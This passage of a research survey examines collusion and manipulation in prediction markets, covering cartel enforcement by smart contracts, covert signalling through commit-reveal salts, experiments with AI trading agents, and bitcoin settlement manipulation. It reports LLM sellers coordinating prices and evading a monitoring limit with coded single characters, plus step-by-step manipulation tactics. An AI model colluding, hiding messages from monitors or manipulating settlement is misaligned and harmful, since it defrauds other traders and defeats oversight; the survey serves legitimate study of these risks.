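Sealing the forecasts helps a little against a different trick, which an agent can carry out alone. Chen, Devanur and colleagues show in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that a single participant can lock in a profit by reporting the weighted average of everyone else's forecasts. Against the agents at 40%, 50% and 90%, a fourth agent that also wagers $100 and reports 60% wins $3.50 regardless of the result. Chen and colleagues point out that in a one-shot contest the agent doesn't know the other reports, so it can't work out the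 average. It may not need the exact average, though. In this example, any report between about 55% and 64% avoids a loss, and the price on an open market might be a good enough guide. Members of a coalition don't have to guess, because they can share their forecasts before sealing them.

Chen and colleagues also redesigned the rule to remove the lone participant's profit. Their version compares each agent's score with the score the others' average forecast would have earned, and the organiser keeps what is left over. The fourth agent gets nothing for reporting 60%. But the new rule doesn't stop coalitions. With the six agents above, the three that collude gain $11.20 for certain, more than under the old rule. The money comes out of the organiser's profit, which falls from $12.40 to $1.20.

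Neyman and Roughgarden found a rule that rules out guaranteed coalition profits altogether. With m agents, each one receives

S(own forecast) − (m − 1)² × S(average of the others) + α × (others' average probability for the actual outcome)

where S is a quadratic score and α is a constant that must be either negative or sufficiently large. The first two terms make a coalition's total reward depend only on the average of its members' reports, so three reports of 60% earn the same in total as 40%, 50% and 90%. The last term ensures that changing the average lowers the coalition's reward in at least one outcome.

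This settled a question that Chun and Shachter had left open, though they had thought a positive answer unlikely. But with more than two agents, the rewards under the new rule don't sum to a fixed amount, so the organiser has to cover the difference, which a self-financing pool cannot do. Edwards (2024) also notes in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* that experts can still collude under the rule to raise their expected rewards, although they can't guarantee the extra profit.

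Visible prices can support tacit collusion even in a single market. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two traders, Alice and Bob, who bet on the average of their own two votes. Each in turn moves the displayed forecast and earns the resulting improvement in its score. Suppose a full point of score is worth $100 and the forecast starts at 50%. Alice could move it to 100%, but with a quadratic score she stops at 75%. Bob then moves it to 100%, both vote Yes, and Alice earns $18.75 and Bob $6.25.

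If Alice had moved the forecast to 80%, Bob would have made only $4 by voting with her. He could have made $9 by moving it back to 50% and voting No, and Alice would have lost $9. She therefore leaves him enough profit to keep him on her side, without any discussion between them. In one of Chakraborty and Das's examples, she does this if there is more than about a 5% chance that Bob will trade. Others can then learn little from her price about what she knows, because she would set it at 75% for a wide range of beliefs. Hiding the price until both had traded would prevent this arrangement, because Bob could not see whether Alice had left him a share.

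### Making the cartel's promises enforceable

Courts do not normally enforce agreements to restrict competition, so cartels usually depend on trust and the threat of retaliation. A smart contract can replace both. Before the round, the two agents in the pool each lock $11 in a contract and register the accounts they will bet from. After the public reveal, the contract checks the stakes. If an account put more than $250 on Yes, the contract pays that agent's deposit to its partner. Cheating gains at most $10.10, which is less than the deposit, so the δ of 0.51 no longer matters and neither agent would cheat even if they never meet again.

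Publishing only the pool's totals doesn't prevent this, because the side contract can require each member to open its own bet. The contract could instead accept a zero-knowledge proof that a committed stake is at most $250, which would keep the exact bet off the public record. A member that doesn't supply the proof by the deadline would lose its deposit.

With trusted hardware, the agents could go further and send their private estimates to a shared program inside a protected chip, which would calculate the joint stake, place the bets and divide the winnings. Each member could check the chip's certificate to see that the program follows the agreed rules. Outsiders would see ordinary bets from ordinary accounts. The program could also hold the only keys to those accounts, so no member could place an extra bet from them. The physical attacks on current chips would threaten a cartel as much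 as a pool, since a member that extracted the chip's signing keys could deceive its partners.

Neither tool solves the problem of hidden accounts. The contract can check only registered accounts, and the chip cannot stop an owner from running another agent elsewhere with other money. A member could comply from its registered account and still place the extra $225 through a stranger's account. The members could respond by fining everyone whenever the Yes total looks too high, but they would again be guessing from noisy totals. Enforceable contracts work best where identities are hard to obtain, so a strict identity check in the pool could help a cartel police its members.

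### Protocols designed to prevent collusion

Ordinary cryptographic protocols protect honest participants from dishonest ones, but they generally aren't designed to stop the dishonest ones from coordinating. Collusion-free protocols have a stricter goal, which is roughly that dishonest participants can coordinate no better during the protocol than if each dealt separately with a perfectly trustworthy operator.

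Almost any message with a random part can carry a hidden message. In commit-reveal, an agent chooses its own salt. To tell its partner that it estimates an 80.0% chance of rain, it can write the estimate as 800 and try salts until the first ten binary digits of the hash equal that number. This takes about a thousand attempts, which a laptop completes in milliseconds. The hash looks random to everyone else and passes every check, and nobody can prove afterwards that the agent picked the salt on purpose.

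One solution is to allow each participant only one valid message at each step, apart from the move itself, so that the choice of message can't carry a signal. Some designs do this with physical objects such as opaque envelopes, with the participants in one place where everyone can see who sends what. Another solution sends all messages through a mediator that mixes fresh randomness into them before passing them on. In the salt example, the partner would receive a different hash, and the hidden 800 would be lost. With suitable cryptography, the mediator doesn't have to learn the bets, but it does have to do the mixing honestly. A mediator that sides with the cartel could pass signals along.

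Both approaches assume that participants have no other way to communicate while the protocol runs. That is plausible for people playing cards in a supervised room, but agents on the internet can communicate through email, a shared file, a messaging system such as AgentMarket's, or the timing of an unrelated payment.

An operator could come closer to meeting this assumption with software than with people, by running every agent on its own machines and cutting off outside connections during the betting. The agents would then need a shared news feed, and bettors with private sources would lose much of their advantage. The agents could still arrive with an agreed rule such as "never stake more than $250". They could also learn from the results of earlier rounds to keep their stakes low, without messaging each other.

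## Do AI trading agents collude in experiments?

Language-model agents in simulated markets often keep prices well above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. There is much less evidence that they would punish a rival for competing harder, which is how cartels hold together. If agents in a betting pool hold back only out of habit, a newcomer that bets more aggressively can take their profits without provoking a response, but if they would punish it, the newcomer may do better to hold back too.

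### Simple learning algorithms

In the best-known early study, Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that repeatedly set prices for similar products. Each firm used a Q-learning program, which keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation, tries actions at random at first, and increasingly picks the one with the best record. The two programs couldn't exchange messages, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. They also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026).

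Dou, Goldstein and Ji later put Q-learning programs into a simulated financial market based on a standard model by Albert Kyle. A few informed traders know what an asset is worth, while others trade at random. A dealer sees only the total of all orders and raises the price as that total grows. An informed trader's order therefore moves the price against it, and informed traders earn more as a group if each holds back. In the two-trader version in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026), a competing trader orders 0.71 units for every dollar by which the asset's value differs from its average, while a cartel member orders 0.53. The cartel earns one eighth more than the two traders would by competing.

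Dou and colleagues found two ways for the programs to reach high profits. When there was little random trading, each program traded more aggressively after the other had done so, which acted as a threat. When there was a lot of random trading, the programs made the same learning error. A program that loses money on a large order through bad luck wrongly learns that large orders are unprofitable and stops placing them. Each program makes this error separately, so they all trade too little and profit as a result.

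Tran and Yu re-ran this market and found clear evidence only of the learning error. With a lot of random trading, the programs closed 86% of the gap between competitive trading and a cartel. But when Tran and Yu forced one program to trade harder, the other didn't react, and the first gained 23% of a competitive period's profit. Later punishment can't deter programs that consider only the current period, yet these programs held back even more. The effect disappeared when the programs could also learn what the orders they hadn't placed would have earned. With little random trading, the other program did react, but so weakly that trading harder still raised the first program's profit.

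### Language models in a double auction

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested language models in a market where buyers and sellers both post prices. Each of five sellers could supply one lot of metal per round at a cost of $80, and each of five buyers valued a lot at $100. After each round, the software matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. The competitive price was $90, halfway between the cost and the value. Each session lasted 30 rounds, and in the basic version every seller could send the other sellers one message per round. Agrawal and colleagues compared 10 sessions with messages and 10 without.

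The researchers then added two kinds of pressure. In the oversight sessions, the prompt warned sellers that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke the licence of anyone caught colluding. Another language model read the messages, and if it found strong signs of collusion, the software limited all sellers to five characters per message for the rest of the session. In the profit-pressure sessions, a note from the chief executive said that management was tracking the average price of each agent's trades and that an agent without healthy margins would be "decommissioned".

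The table gives the average trade price and the sellers' combined profit. The last column is a rough estimate of the number of trades, found by dividing the combined profit by the average margin (the average price minus $80).

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Estimated trades, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 80 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
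| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and profit pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and profit pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

In sessions with messages, sellers asked for more than $90 on average, and their asking prices moved closer together over the session. A language model that rated each seller's private reasoning also found more attempts to coordinate. But the evidence from actual trades is weak, because the 95% confidence interval for the average trade price with messages ($88.06 to $92.87) includes the competitive price and overlaps with the interval for sessions without messages.

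Oversight lowered prices, but it combined a threat with a limit on communication, so the experiment cannot show which of them worked. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate after the limit, using single characters such as a downward arrow. When sellers faced both oversight and profit pressure, prices were about as high as under profit pressure alone. But the chief executive's note rewarded a high average price per trade, so a seller could have followed it by refusing low offers, without trying to cooperate with other sellers.

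Earnings were lower for the sellers who coordinated more often, because they sold less. If all five had sold a lot every round at $90, they would have earned $1,500 together, more than twice the average in any condition. A successful cartel should earn more than competing sellers, but these sellers earned much less.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, by Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), suggests another explanation for prices like these. They repeated a classic 1962 experiment in which human traders who knew only their own costs or values gradually arrived at the competitive price. The language models could not send messages, and none of the three models tested fully reached the competitive price of $2.00. In the fifth and last round, trades averaged $2.24 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, $2.13 with GPT-5.4-mini and $1.82 with GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 traders averaged only two to four trades per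 round, instead of the efficient six, because they kept improving their own offers by a cent rather than accepting another trader's.

Agrawal and colleagues treat one-cent price cuts in a stalled market as a possible signal between colluding sellers. Struski and colleagues saw the same cuts in their own market, but prices there were below the competitive level, which colluding sellers would not want. High prices and tiny price changes are therefore poor evidence of collusion when language models trade badly for other reasons.

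### More rivals, and rivals that differ

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces Q-learning with language models in the pricing game of Calvano and colleagues. Two copies of an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) set prices for up to 1,000 rounds. They were given their own costs and profits and both firms' past prices, but were not told how demand worked. They settled at $1.80 on average over ten runs when instructed to value future profits, and at $1.47 when instructed to consider only the current round. The competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about $1.92.

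Keppo and colleagues then added more sellers and reported that collusion weakened with four and did not emerge with five. They compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers join. Lee used the same demand formula and gives $1.33 for four sellers. The formula yields about $1.37 for three and $1.31 for five. The table compares prices with both $1.47 and the competitive price for each number of sellers.

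| Sellers | Average price | Rise over $1.47, as reported | Competitive price for that number | Rise over that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Prices still fall sharply from three sellers to five, but five sellers no longer look almost competitive. The figure for five is also an underestimate, because those sellers never settled on a common price and Keppo and colleagues reported the lowest of the five prices in the last round. Three sellers did best, charging $2.00, the same price a monopolist selling all three products would charge.

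Prices were also lower when the two sellers differed. When one seller could no longer see its rival's past prices, prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the seller without the data stayed at $1.60, and the other undercut it at $1.55. When one seller looked ahead and the other considered only the current round, prices were 10% above the competitive level. The effect of unequal data may depend on the model. In a smaller test with GPT-5-mini, prices fell only from 57% to 42% above the competitive level.

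When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning program, the market did not settle in any of 20 runs. They count a market as settled if all prices stay within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. They conclude that algorithms of different types cannot interpret each other's signals. But the lower of the two final prices was 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learning program had stopped learning, and 8% above when it was still learning. The 8% is slightly more than the 7% they found with unequal data, so the pairing mainly made prices less stable.

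Telling the agents not to collude reduced collusion more than any of these differences did. When the prompt told two GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, they charged $1.04, barely more than their cost of $1.00. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have little reason to add such an instruction, and that a regulator might be unable to check whether they had.

Lee tested whether sellers collude less when they use models from different companies. Four sellers played the same kind of pricing game for 200 rounds, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Lee ran 20 markets for each of 11 combinations of models and measured the share of a cartel's extra profit that the sellers captured. That share was 79% when all four used Claude, 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. When all four used GPT, they earned less than competing sellers would, because their prices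 drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

Mixed markets captured 31% on average and single-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were combined mattered more. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured 92%, more than either model did in single-model markets. Two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers captured 73%, three times what DeepSeek sellers achieved among themselves. Only the market with one seller from each company was clearly less collusive than the single-model average. It captured 2%, with an average price of $1.41, close to the competitive $1.33. Even this result remains significant in only one of Lee's two tests after correcting for the number of comparisons.

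Lee traces the pattern to opening prices. Gemini always started at $3.00 and Claude at $2.50, both above the monopoly price of $2.05. Prices fell for about 30 rounds, after which these two models barely changed theirs. Markets with Gemini started higher and usually leveled off at higher prices. DeepSeek sellers priced a few cents below the Gemini sellers and earned more.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Keppo and colleagues mostly varied the sellers' goals, data or type of algorithm, whereas Lee gave different language models the same goal and data. In their test closest to Lee's, Keppo and colleagues paired a large and a small DeepSeek model, which still priced 21% above the competitive level, so changing the model alone made little difference there either. Keppo and colleagues also started with a pair whose prices were already most of the way to the monopoly level,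 so a change had more room to lower prices than to raise them. Lee's single-model markets ranged from very collusive to not collusive at all, so mixing models could increase or reduce collusion.

These results are evidence against relying on a variety of AI suppliers to keep a market competitive. Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators encourage firms to use different algorithms, but in Lee's markets, adding one company's model could raise prices for everyone.

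### Forcing an agent to cheat

Lee's data also cast doubt on whether threats of retaliatory price cuts kept prices high. After round 30, when a rival had just undercut it, Gemini cut its price only 22% of the time and Claude only 18%. Tran and Yu set out to test for such threats directly.

High profits alone don't show that trading agents are colluding. In one experiment, copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, learned to trade against each other in Kyle's market through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned more. The copies learned to order a quantity exactly equal to the number they were shown as the asset's value. In a market with twice the usual amount of random trading, that happens to be almost what a cartel would order, and the copies earned about 15% more than competing traders would. But they were not colluding, since each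 ordered the same amount when it was the only informed trader, and neither reacted when the other traded more aggressively.

Tran and Yu test whether agents would enforce high prices by making two copies of a running market, including the agents' histories and all future random numbers. In one copy, they force an agent to deviate for one period. In the other, they let it act normally. They then compare the rival's next move in each copy. Suppose both agents charge $1.81 and the forced agent cuts its price to $1.63. If the rival drops to $1.63 in that copy but stays at $1.81 in the other, it has matched the full cut, and Tran and Yu score its response as 1.

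When a rival cuts its price, even a firm that isn't trying to punish it would lower its own price somewhat, because doing so now earns it more. In this game, such a firm would match 29% to 44% of the cut. To identify punishment, Tran and Yu therefore look for a larger response than that and for a loss to the agent that cheated.

In one check, they multiply all the money amounts by ten. An agent that reasons about the market should then multiply its prices by ten, but one with a fixed habit, such as charging half a unit above cost, will not. In another, they tell some agents to punish cheating, to make sure that the test detects punishment. The test detected it when those agents could see each other's prices or orders. It also confirmed that Q-learning programs punish in the pricing game, where the programs answered a price cut with one 1.3 times as large.

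In the pricing game, the strategy that small language models learned depended on the rival they trained against. A model trained against copies of itself learned to charge about half a unit above cost, which is close to the competitive price. It ignored its rival's price, and no run of this kind produced an agent that punished a rival for cheating. Tran and Yu explain that a copy never cheats systematically, so the model has no chance to learn a response.

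Tran and Yu also trained the model against a scripted rival that always copied its last price. Undercutting such a rival brings only a brief gain, and the model learned to keep its price high. When they paired the trained model with a copy of itself, both charged twice their cost and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. But the model had not learned to deter undercutting. When either copy cut its price by 10%, the other did not respond, so the cut was profitable.

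A third scripted rival cheated by cutting the monopoly price by 10% to 25% in about half of all periods. An expensive price war would have stopped it for ten periods, but the model never learned to start one and learned to match the cuts instead. Copies of this model also charged twice their cost and earned almost exactly as much as the previous pair. In four of nine training runs, however, each copy matched a 10% cut in full and kept its price down for several periods, so the cut lost money.

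The table shows how often training led competing copies of a model to set high prices, and how often the copies would have enforced those prices. A price counts as high if it is at least halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The model is Qwen3-0.6B unless the table lists another.

| Training | Runs | High prices | High prices enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a rival that copies the last price | 3 | 3 | 0 |
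| Against a cheater | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Against a cheater, with a different learning algorithm | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Against a cheater, larger Qwen3 models | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Against a cheater, Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Against a cheater, with price wars forced into training | 4 | 4 | 1 |

With only nine runs, four cases are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 14% to 79%. The enforcement was also weak. Two of the four cases were narrow, and price cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war.

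The models failed to learn the price war because they started one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating per run. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one response out of ten during training, the model learned it in every run, but in most runs it started price wars only in situations like those where Tran and Yu had forced them. A developer could therefore accidentally train agents to retaliate, for instance by training them against rivals that cheat. This seems less likely if the developer trains agents only against copies of themselves.

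Agents that were prompted but not specially trained rarely punished rivals. None of the untrained traders in Kyle's market did so without instructions. Of nine pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 clearly did, matching a rival's 10% price cut in full. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

The agents' statements poorly predicted their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and open models did so in up to 16%, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. When Tran and Yu let traders based on another model, Qwen3-8B, exchange messages, about 80% of the messages proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and no trader responded when another deviated from the group. This mismatch also weakens the evidence from the double auctions, where Agrawal and colleagues measured coordination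 partly from sellers' private reasoning.

An older statistical test has a similar problem. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 pricing agents kept prices high. They also found that each agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, which they took as a sign of punishment. Tran and Yu obtained the same pattern from a model instructed to consider only current profit. Punishment doesn't serve that goal, because it costs money now and pays off only later.

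More capable agents might behave differently. The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters and much less training time than the Q-learning programs. Tran and Yu did not test agents that can use tools, or the most advanced models from companies other than OpenAI. Their test also forces a deviation of only one period, so it could miss an agent that tolerates one deviation but punishes repeated ones.

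### Which results apply to a sealed pool

These experiments used pricing games, double auctions and Kyle's market with a dealer. Kyle's market is the closest to a pool. In both, an agent decides how much to commit, committing more worsens its terms, and a cartel works by having its members commit less. Two traders in Kyle's market can sustain a cartel if they value the next period at least 53% as much as the current one, compared with 51% for the two agents in the earlier pool example. Untrained language models never punished each other in this market, even when they could see each other's orders, which is mildly reassuring.

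The pricing games are less like a pool, because sellers face the same problem every round and can settle on a familiar price. In a pool, each question has its own probability and its own outside money, so the right stake keeps changing. Learning also takes time, and prices in Keppo and colleagues' two-seller markets took 195 rounds on average to meet their test for stability. A pool with a new question every five minutes would reach 195 rounds in about 16 hours, while a pool on election results might never reach that many.

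The information agents see after each round probably matters more than the secrecy of the bets beforehand, because a pool that publishes only totals leaves them guessing who cheated. In a similar setup, Tran and Yu told traders to punish cheating but showed them only the sum of all orders. The traders kept reacting to random changes in that sum, and their response to real cheating was too small to distinguish from zero. However, cheating in that market typically changed the sum by only about a quarter of its random variation. In the earlier pool example, an extra $225 was more than twice the usual variation in outside betting, so cheating would be much easier to notice.

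*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that the information agents receive affects the prices they set. In its simulations, language models that saw a full history of both sellers' prices could keep prices high, while models that received only summaries of their own profits moved towards the competitive price. But the second group also updated its strategy less often and chose prices at random from a range instead of setting a single price, so the missing information may not be the only cause. Hiding the rival's prices from only one seller did not guarantee competitive prices. The seller that could see both prices sometimes set a high price and the other undercut it slightly, so both still charged more than their costs.

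A rule that copies the other agent's last move could also enforce a cartel in a pool. In the earlier example, two agents agreed to stake $250 each, and one could gain $10.10 by staking $475 instead. If its partner saw that stake at the reveal and staked $475 in the next round, while the cheat went back to $250, the cheat would earn $31.65 in that round instead of $50. That loss of $18.35 is larger than what it gained by cheating.

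Punishment would be easier to recognise in a pool than in a pricing game. A seller that maximises only its current profit lowers its price when its rival does, which can look like punishment. A bettor that maximises only its current profit stakes less when it expects its partner to stake more. In the example, it would stake $475 if it expected its partner to stake $250, but only $421 if it expected $475. An agent that raises its stake after its partner has overbet is therefore probably punishing its partner or copying it.

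Fixed habits are a more immediate concern, because hiding the bets doesn't change them. Tran and Yu found that language models without extra reasoning barely adjusted their orders to the size of the market, so the same two traders looked fiercely competitive in a small market and more restrained than a cartel in a large one. Suppose two agents always stake $250 each on an outcome they know to be 80% likely. If outsiders have staked $100 on each side, the market's forecast is 85.7%. With $500 on each side, it is 66.7%, the same as a cartel would produce, and with $5,000 on each side, it is 52.4%. Someone who saw only the last two forecasts might suspect collusion, even though neither agent took any account of the other.

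The forced-deviation test could distinguish these cases in a simulated pool. An experimenter would copy the pool between rounds, make one agent stake $475 instead of $250, and see what its partner stakes in the next round. The experimenter would run the test once with every bet revealed and once with only the totals published, to see whether the information released after each round affects the agents' ability to enforce a cartel.

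## Can an agent profit by changing the event or the data that settles it?

A bettor who can change the result does not need to forecast it. In the rain market with $500 on each side, a $100 bet on Yes loses $8.33 on average if the chance of rain is 50%. If the bettor can pour enough water into the rain gauge used to settle the market, the same bet makes $83.33 for certain.

Tampering pays best when the other bettors have put most of their money on one result and the attacker can bring about the other. Suppose they have staked $800 on No and $200 on Yes. An attacker who bets $100 on Yes and pours water into the gauge gains $266.67, while one who bets $100 on No and keeps the gauge dry gains only $22.22. An attacker can see which result is more profitable to fix if the pool is open, but sealing it hides this at least until betting closes.

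Cryptography can show that a rainfall reading came from the weather service and that nobody altered it on the way to the contract, but it cannot show that the water in the gauge was rain. Someone could also alter the map that settles a question about a war, or pressure a reporter to change a story, and the contract would then receive an authentic copy of a false record. A trader can manipulate a financial price without falsifying any record, because buying enough bitcoin to raise its price changes the real market price.

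### Pushing the price of bitcoin

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by Dai, Jia and Yu, examines this problem in Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts. Up pays $1 if bitcoin's price at the end of the five minutes is at or above its price at the start, and Down pays $1 otherwise. A new round starts every five minutes, day and night. Until August 2026, each contract settled on two readings of a price feed, one at the start and one at the end. The feed came from Chainlink, a company that supplies outside data to blockchains.

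Pushing the price on one large exchange can move Chainlink's feed, even though the feed combines prices from many exchanges. Several data firms each average the price across exchanges, independent computers take the median of those averages, and the network publishes the median of the computers' answers. A push can survive these steps because traders who exploit price gaps between exchanges spread it to the others. The price on Binance, the largest exchange, was typically about 0.025% away from Chainlink's. The Binance price finished on the same side of the starting price as the official result about 85% of the time.

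The price push needed to change the result can also be small. In half of all rounds, bitcoin's price moved by less than 0.066% from start to finish, which is $66 on a price of $100,000.

A trader can therefore buy Up contracts, buy bitcoin on Binance in the last few seconds, and sell the bitcoin after the contract settles. Suppose Up costs 10 cents because bitcoin is slightly below its starting price, and the trader buys 10,000 contracts for $1,000. If a burst of bitcoin buying gives Up a one-in-three chance of winning, the contracts pay $3,333 on average. The plan is then profitable on average if buying and reselling the bitcoin costs less than $2,333. That is 0.14% of $1.7 million, which is about the average net burst in the rounds that Dai and colleagues classed as manipulated. Chainlink's feed correctly reports the price that the trader has moved, so the trader doesn't need to break into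 it.

### What the trading data show

Dai and colleagues compared Binance trading before and after the five-minute contract began trading on 12 February 2026. They measured net order flow, the gap between the amounts that active buyers and active sellers traded. After the launch, net flow in the last ten seconds of a round, relative to the rest of the round, was about 50% higher than before Polymarket offered any of these short contracts. The late increase was about 3.9 times as large in rounds where Up still cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end, when moving the price was most likely to change the result.

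In the next ten seconds, the price reversed about a quarter of the late move in these undecided rounds and a tenth in the others. Real news about bitcoin should have a lasting effect on the price, so the reversal suggests that some late trades served only to move the settlement price.

To find individual cases, Dai and colleagues divided the net flow in the last ten seconds of each round by the typical flow earlier in that round. They labelled the top tenth as manipulated, which gave 1,613 of the 16,073 rounds up to 8 April. Late flow in these rounds was at least 16 times the typical level. The suspect rounds fell more often at night and at weekends, when it takes less money to move the price.

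The table shows how often the less likely side won, with and without a late burst of trading in its favour. The last two columns cover a period after Polymarket changed the settlement rule.

| Favourite's price before the end | Upsets in normal rounds, Feb–Apr | Upsets after a burst, Feb–Apr | Upsets in normal rounds, Aug–Oct | Upsets after a burst, Aug–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41.4% | 65.4% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
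| 60–70 cents | 29.1% | 68.3% | 32.9% | 16.0% |
| 70–80 cents | 17.7% | 54.3% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| 80–90 cents | 8.7% | 54.4% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| 90 cents or more | 1.0% | 34.2% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

From February to April, a burst against a favourite priced at 90 cents or more preceded an upset about a third of the time, compared with one time in a hundred in normal rounds.

However, the label probably includes many rounds that nobody manipulated. A manipulator has no reason to push towards a side that wins 99% of the time anyway, yet 300 of the 604 bursts in the bottom row for that period went that way. The share of rounds meeting the same threshold was 10.3% just before the rule change made late pushes unprofitable, and 6.2% afterwards. Trading conditions may have differed, but this suggests that more than half of the suspect rounds contained large orders placed for other reasons. Such orders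 can also cause upsets, so the table shows what effect a late burst can have, but not how often somebody intended it.

The main innocent explanation Dai and colleagues consider is hedging. A dealer who has sold many Up contracts loses money if bitcoin rises, and may buy bitcoin to offset that risk. But dealers built up this exposure throughout the round, whereas the bitcoin buying came almost entirely at the end. Dai and colleagues add that the value of a contract that is almost certain to win or lose barely responds to bitcoin's price, so a dealer has little to hedge in the rounds with the most surprising upsets.

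### Who gained and who paid

Anyone can calculate the profit of each Polymarket wallet, but the Binance data do not show who placed the late bursts. Dai and colleagues therefore classed a wallet as a manipulator if it traded in at least five suspect rounds and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of 243,155 wallets, 821 met this test. Before fees, these wallets made $8.2 million in the suspect rounds and only $0.1 million in all other rounds. Market makers, the dealers who constantly offer to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million in the suspect rounds. Everyone else, whom Dai and colleagues call retail traders, lost $7.6 million.

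Press accounts also give a figure of $1.28 million. Heid (2026), in *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design*, describes it as retail traders' net loss and the $8.2 million as the manipulators' gross gains. Singapore Management University repeats the $1.28 million in its summary of the research. But the paper puts retail losses in the suspect rounds at $7.6 million, so the $1.28 million must measure something else, and its source is unclear.

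The $8.2 million is also an uncertain measure of what manipulators earned. Choosing wallets because they made money guarantees a large total, even if some were just lucky. Lucky wallets would also tend to break even in the other rounds, so comparing the two doesn't rule out luck. The retail group is mostly what remains after removing these winners, which makes its losses look larger. A fairer estimate would choose the wallets using half of the suspect rounds and add up their profits in the other half. The total also leaves out any manipulators who split their profits among several wallets and kept each below $2,000.

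### Why longer contracts are harder to manipulate

Dai and colleagues built a model to explain why the contract's length matters. In the model, some bitcoin traders know what bitcoin is worth and others trade at random. A dealer on the bitcoin exchange sees each order but not who sent it, and adjusts the price for what the sender might know. Sometimes a manipulator has bought the contract and can place the last bitcoin order before settlement.

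A manipulator who holds Up buys bitcoin only if the price has fallen, because otherwise Up is likely to win anyway. The dealer knows that a late purchase may be an attempt to raise the price, so it raises the price less in response. If the manipulator tries this too often, each purchase moves the price less, so the manipulator does best to limit how often it tries.

Ordinary buyers lose even in rounds without a manipulator. Sometimes an honest late purchase would have brought the price back to its starting level, but the dealer discounts it as possible manipulation, so the price stays too low. In the paper's numerical example, ordinary buyers pay 50 cents for a contract that pays out only 47% of the time. The model's formulas imply that the manipulator takes part in about 4% of these rounds, so even rare manipulation can make the contract a losing purchase for ordinary buyers.

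A push can decide the result only if the earlier orders have left the price close to where it started. If informed traders place 30% of those orders, the price ends up close enough half the time after one order, 26% of the time after five, and 10% of the time after 15. The model therefore predicts less manipulation in longer contracts.

Dai and colleagues tested this on Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which began trading in October 2025. Large traders often schedule orders for round times such as quarter past the hour, so they adjusted for the pattern at the same times before the contract existed to avoid mistaking those orders for manipulation. They found only a 7% increase in late order flow, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract, and no reversal afterwards. The fifteen-minute contract was the most heavily traded of its kind at the time, so a lack of money to win is unlikely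 to explain these results.

### Averaging the settlement price

Polymarket made late pushes harder by averaging the price. Its five-minute contract used a 30-second average for a week. From 14 August 2026, it compared the average price over the 60 seconds before the start of the round with the average over the round's last 60 seconds. A trader who raises bitcoin by 0.06% for only the last ten seconds raises the final average by 0.01%. To raise that average by 0.06%, the trader must raise the price by 0.36% for those ten seconds or keep it 0.06% higher for the whole minute while others sell.

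The results changed sharply. Between 14 August and 31 October, bursts against favourites priced at 90 cents or more preceded upsets in 2.5% of cases, close to the usual 2.0%. The extra late trading in undecided rounds also disappeared. Some trading shifted to earlier in the final minute, but Dai and colleagues found little evidence that manipulators had begun pushing the price for the full 60 seconds.

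They also followed 921 wallets that met the manipulator test in the 79 days before the change. These wallets had made $7.4 million in suspect rounds. In the 79 days from 14 August, 323 of them still traded, and together they made $8,000 in such rounds. If part of the earlier profit was luck, some of that fall would have happened anyway. The stronger evidence that averaging worked is that late bursts stopped changing the results, which luck does not explain.

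### When bettors decide the result themselves

Some bettors have more direct control over an event than a bitcoin trader has over a price. Chakraborty and Das give the example of a congressional staff member who knows more than the public about a coming vote and can influence it. In their model, described earlier, two traders, Alice and Bob, bet on the average of their own votes. Alice trades first, and Bob may or may not trade after her.

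Once Alice has moved the forecast above 50%, her most profitable vote is Yes, whatever she privately knows and however Bob votes. How far she moves it depends on whether she expects Bob to trade. If he doesn't trade, the model assumes he votes honestly, so she has to predict his vote. Suppose she thinks his information is 75% likely to favour Yes and there is only a 2% chance that he trades. With the quadratic score used earlier, she sets the forecast at 86.75%, which is her true estimate of the average vote, so other people can learn something from the price.

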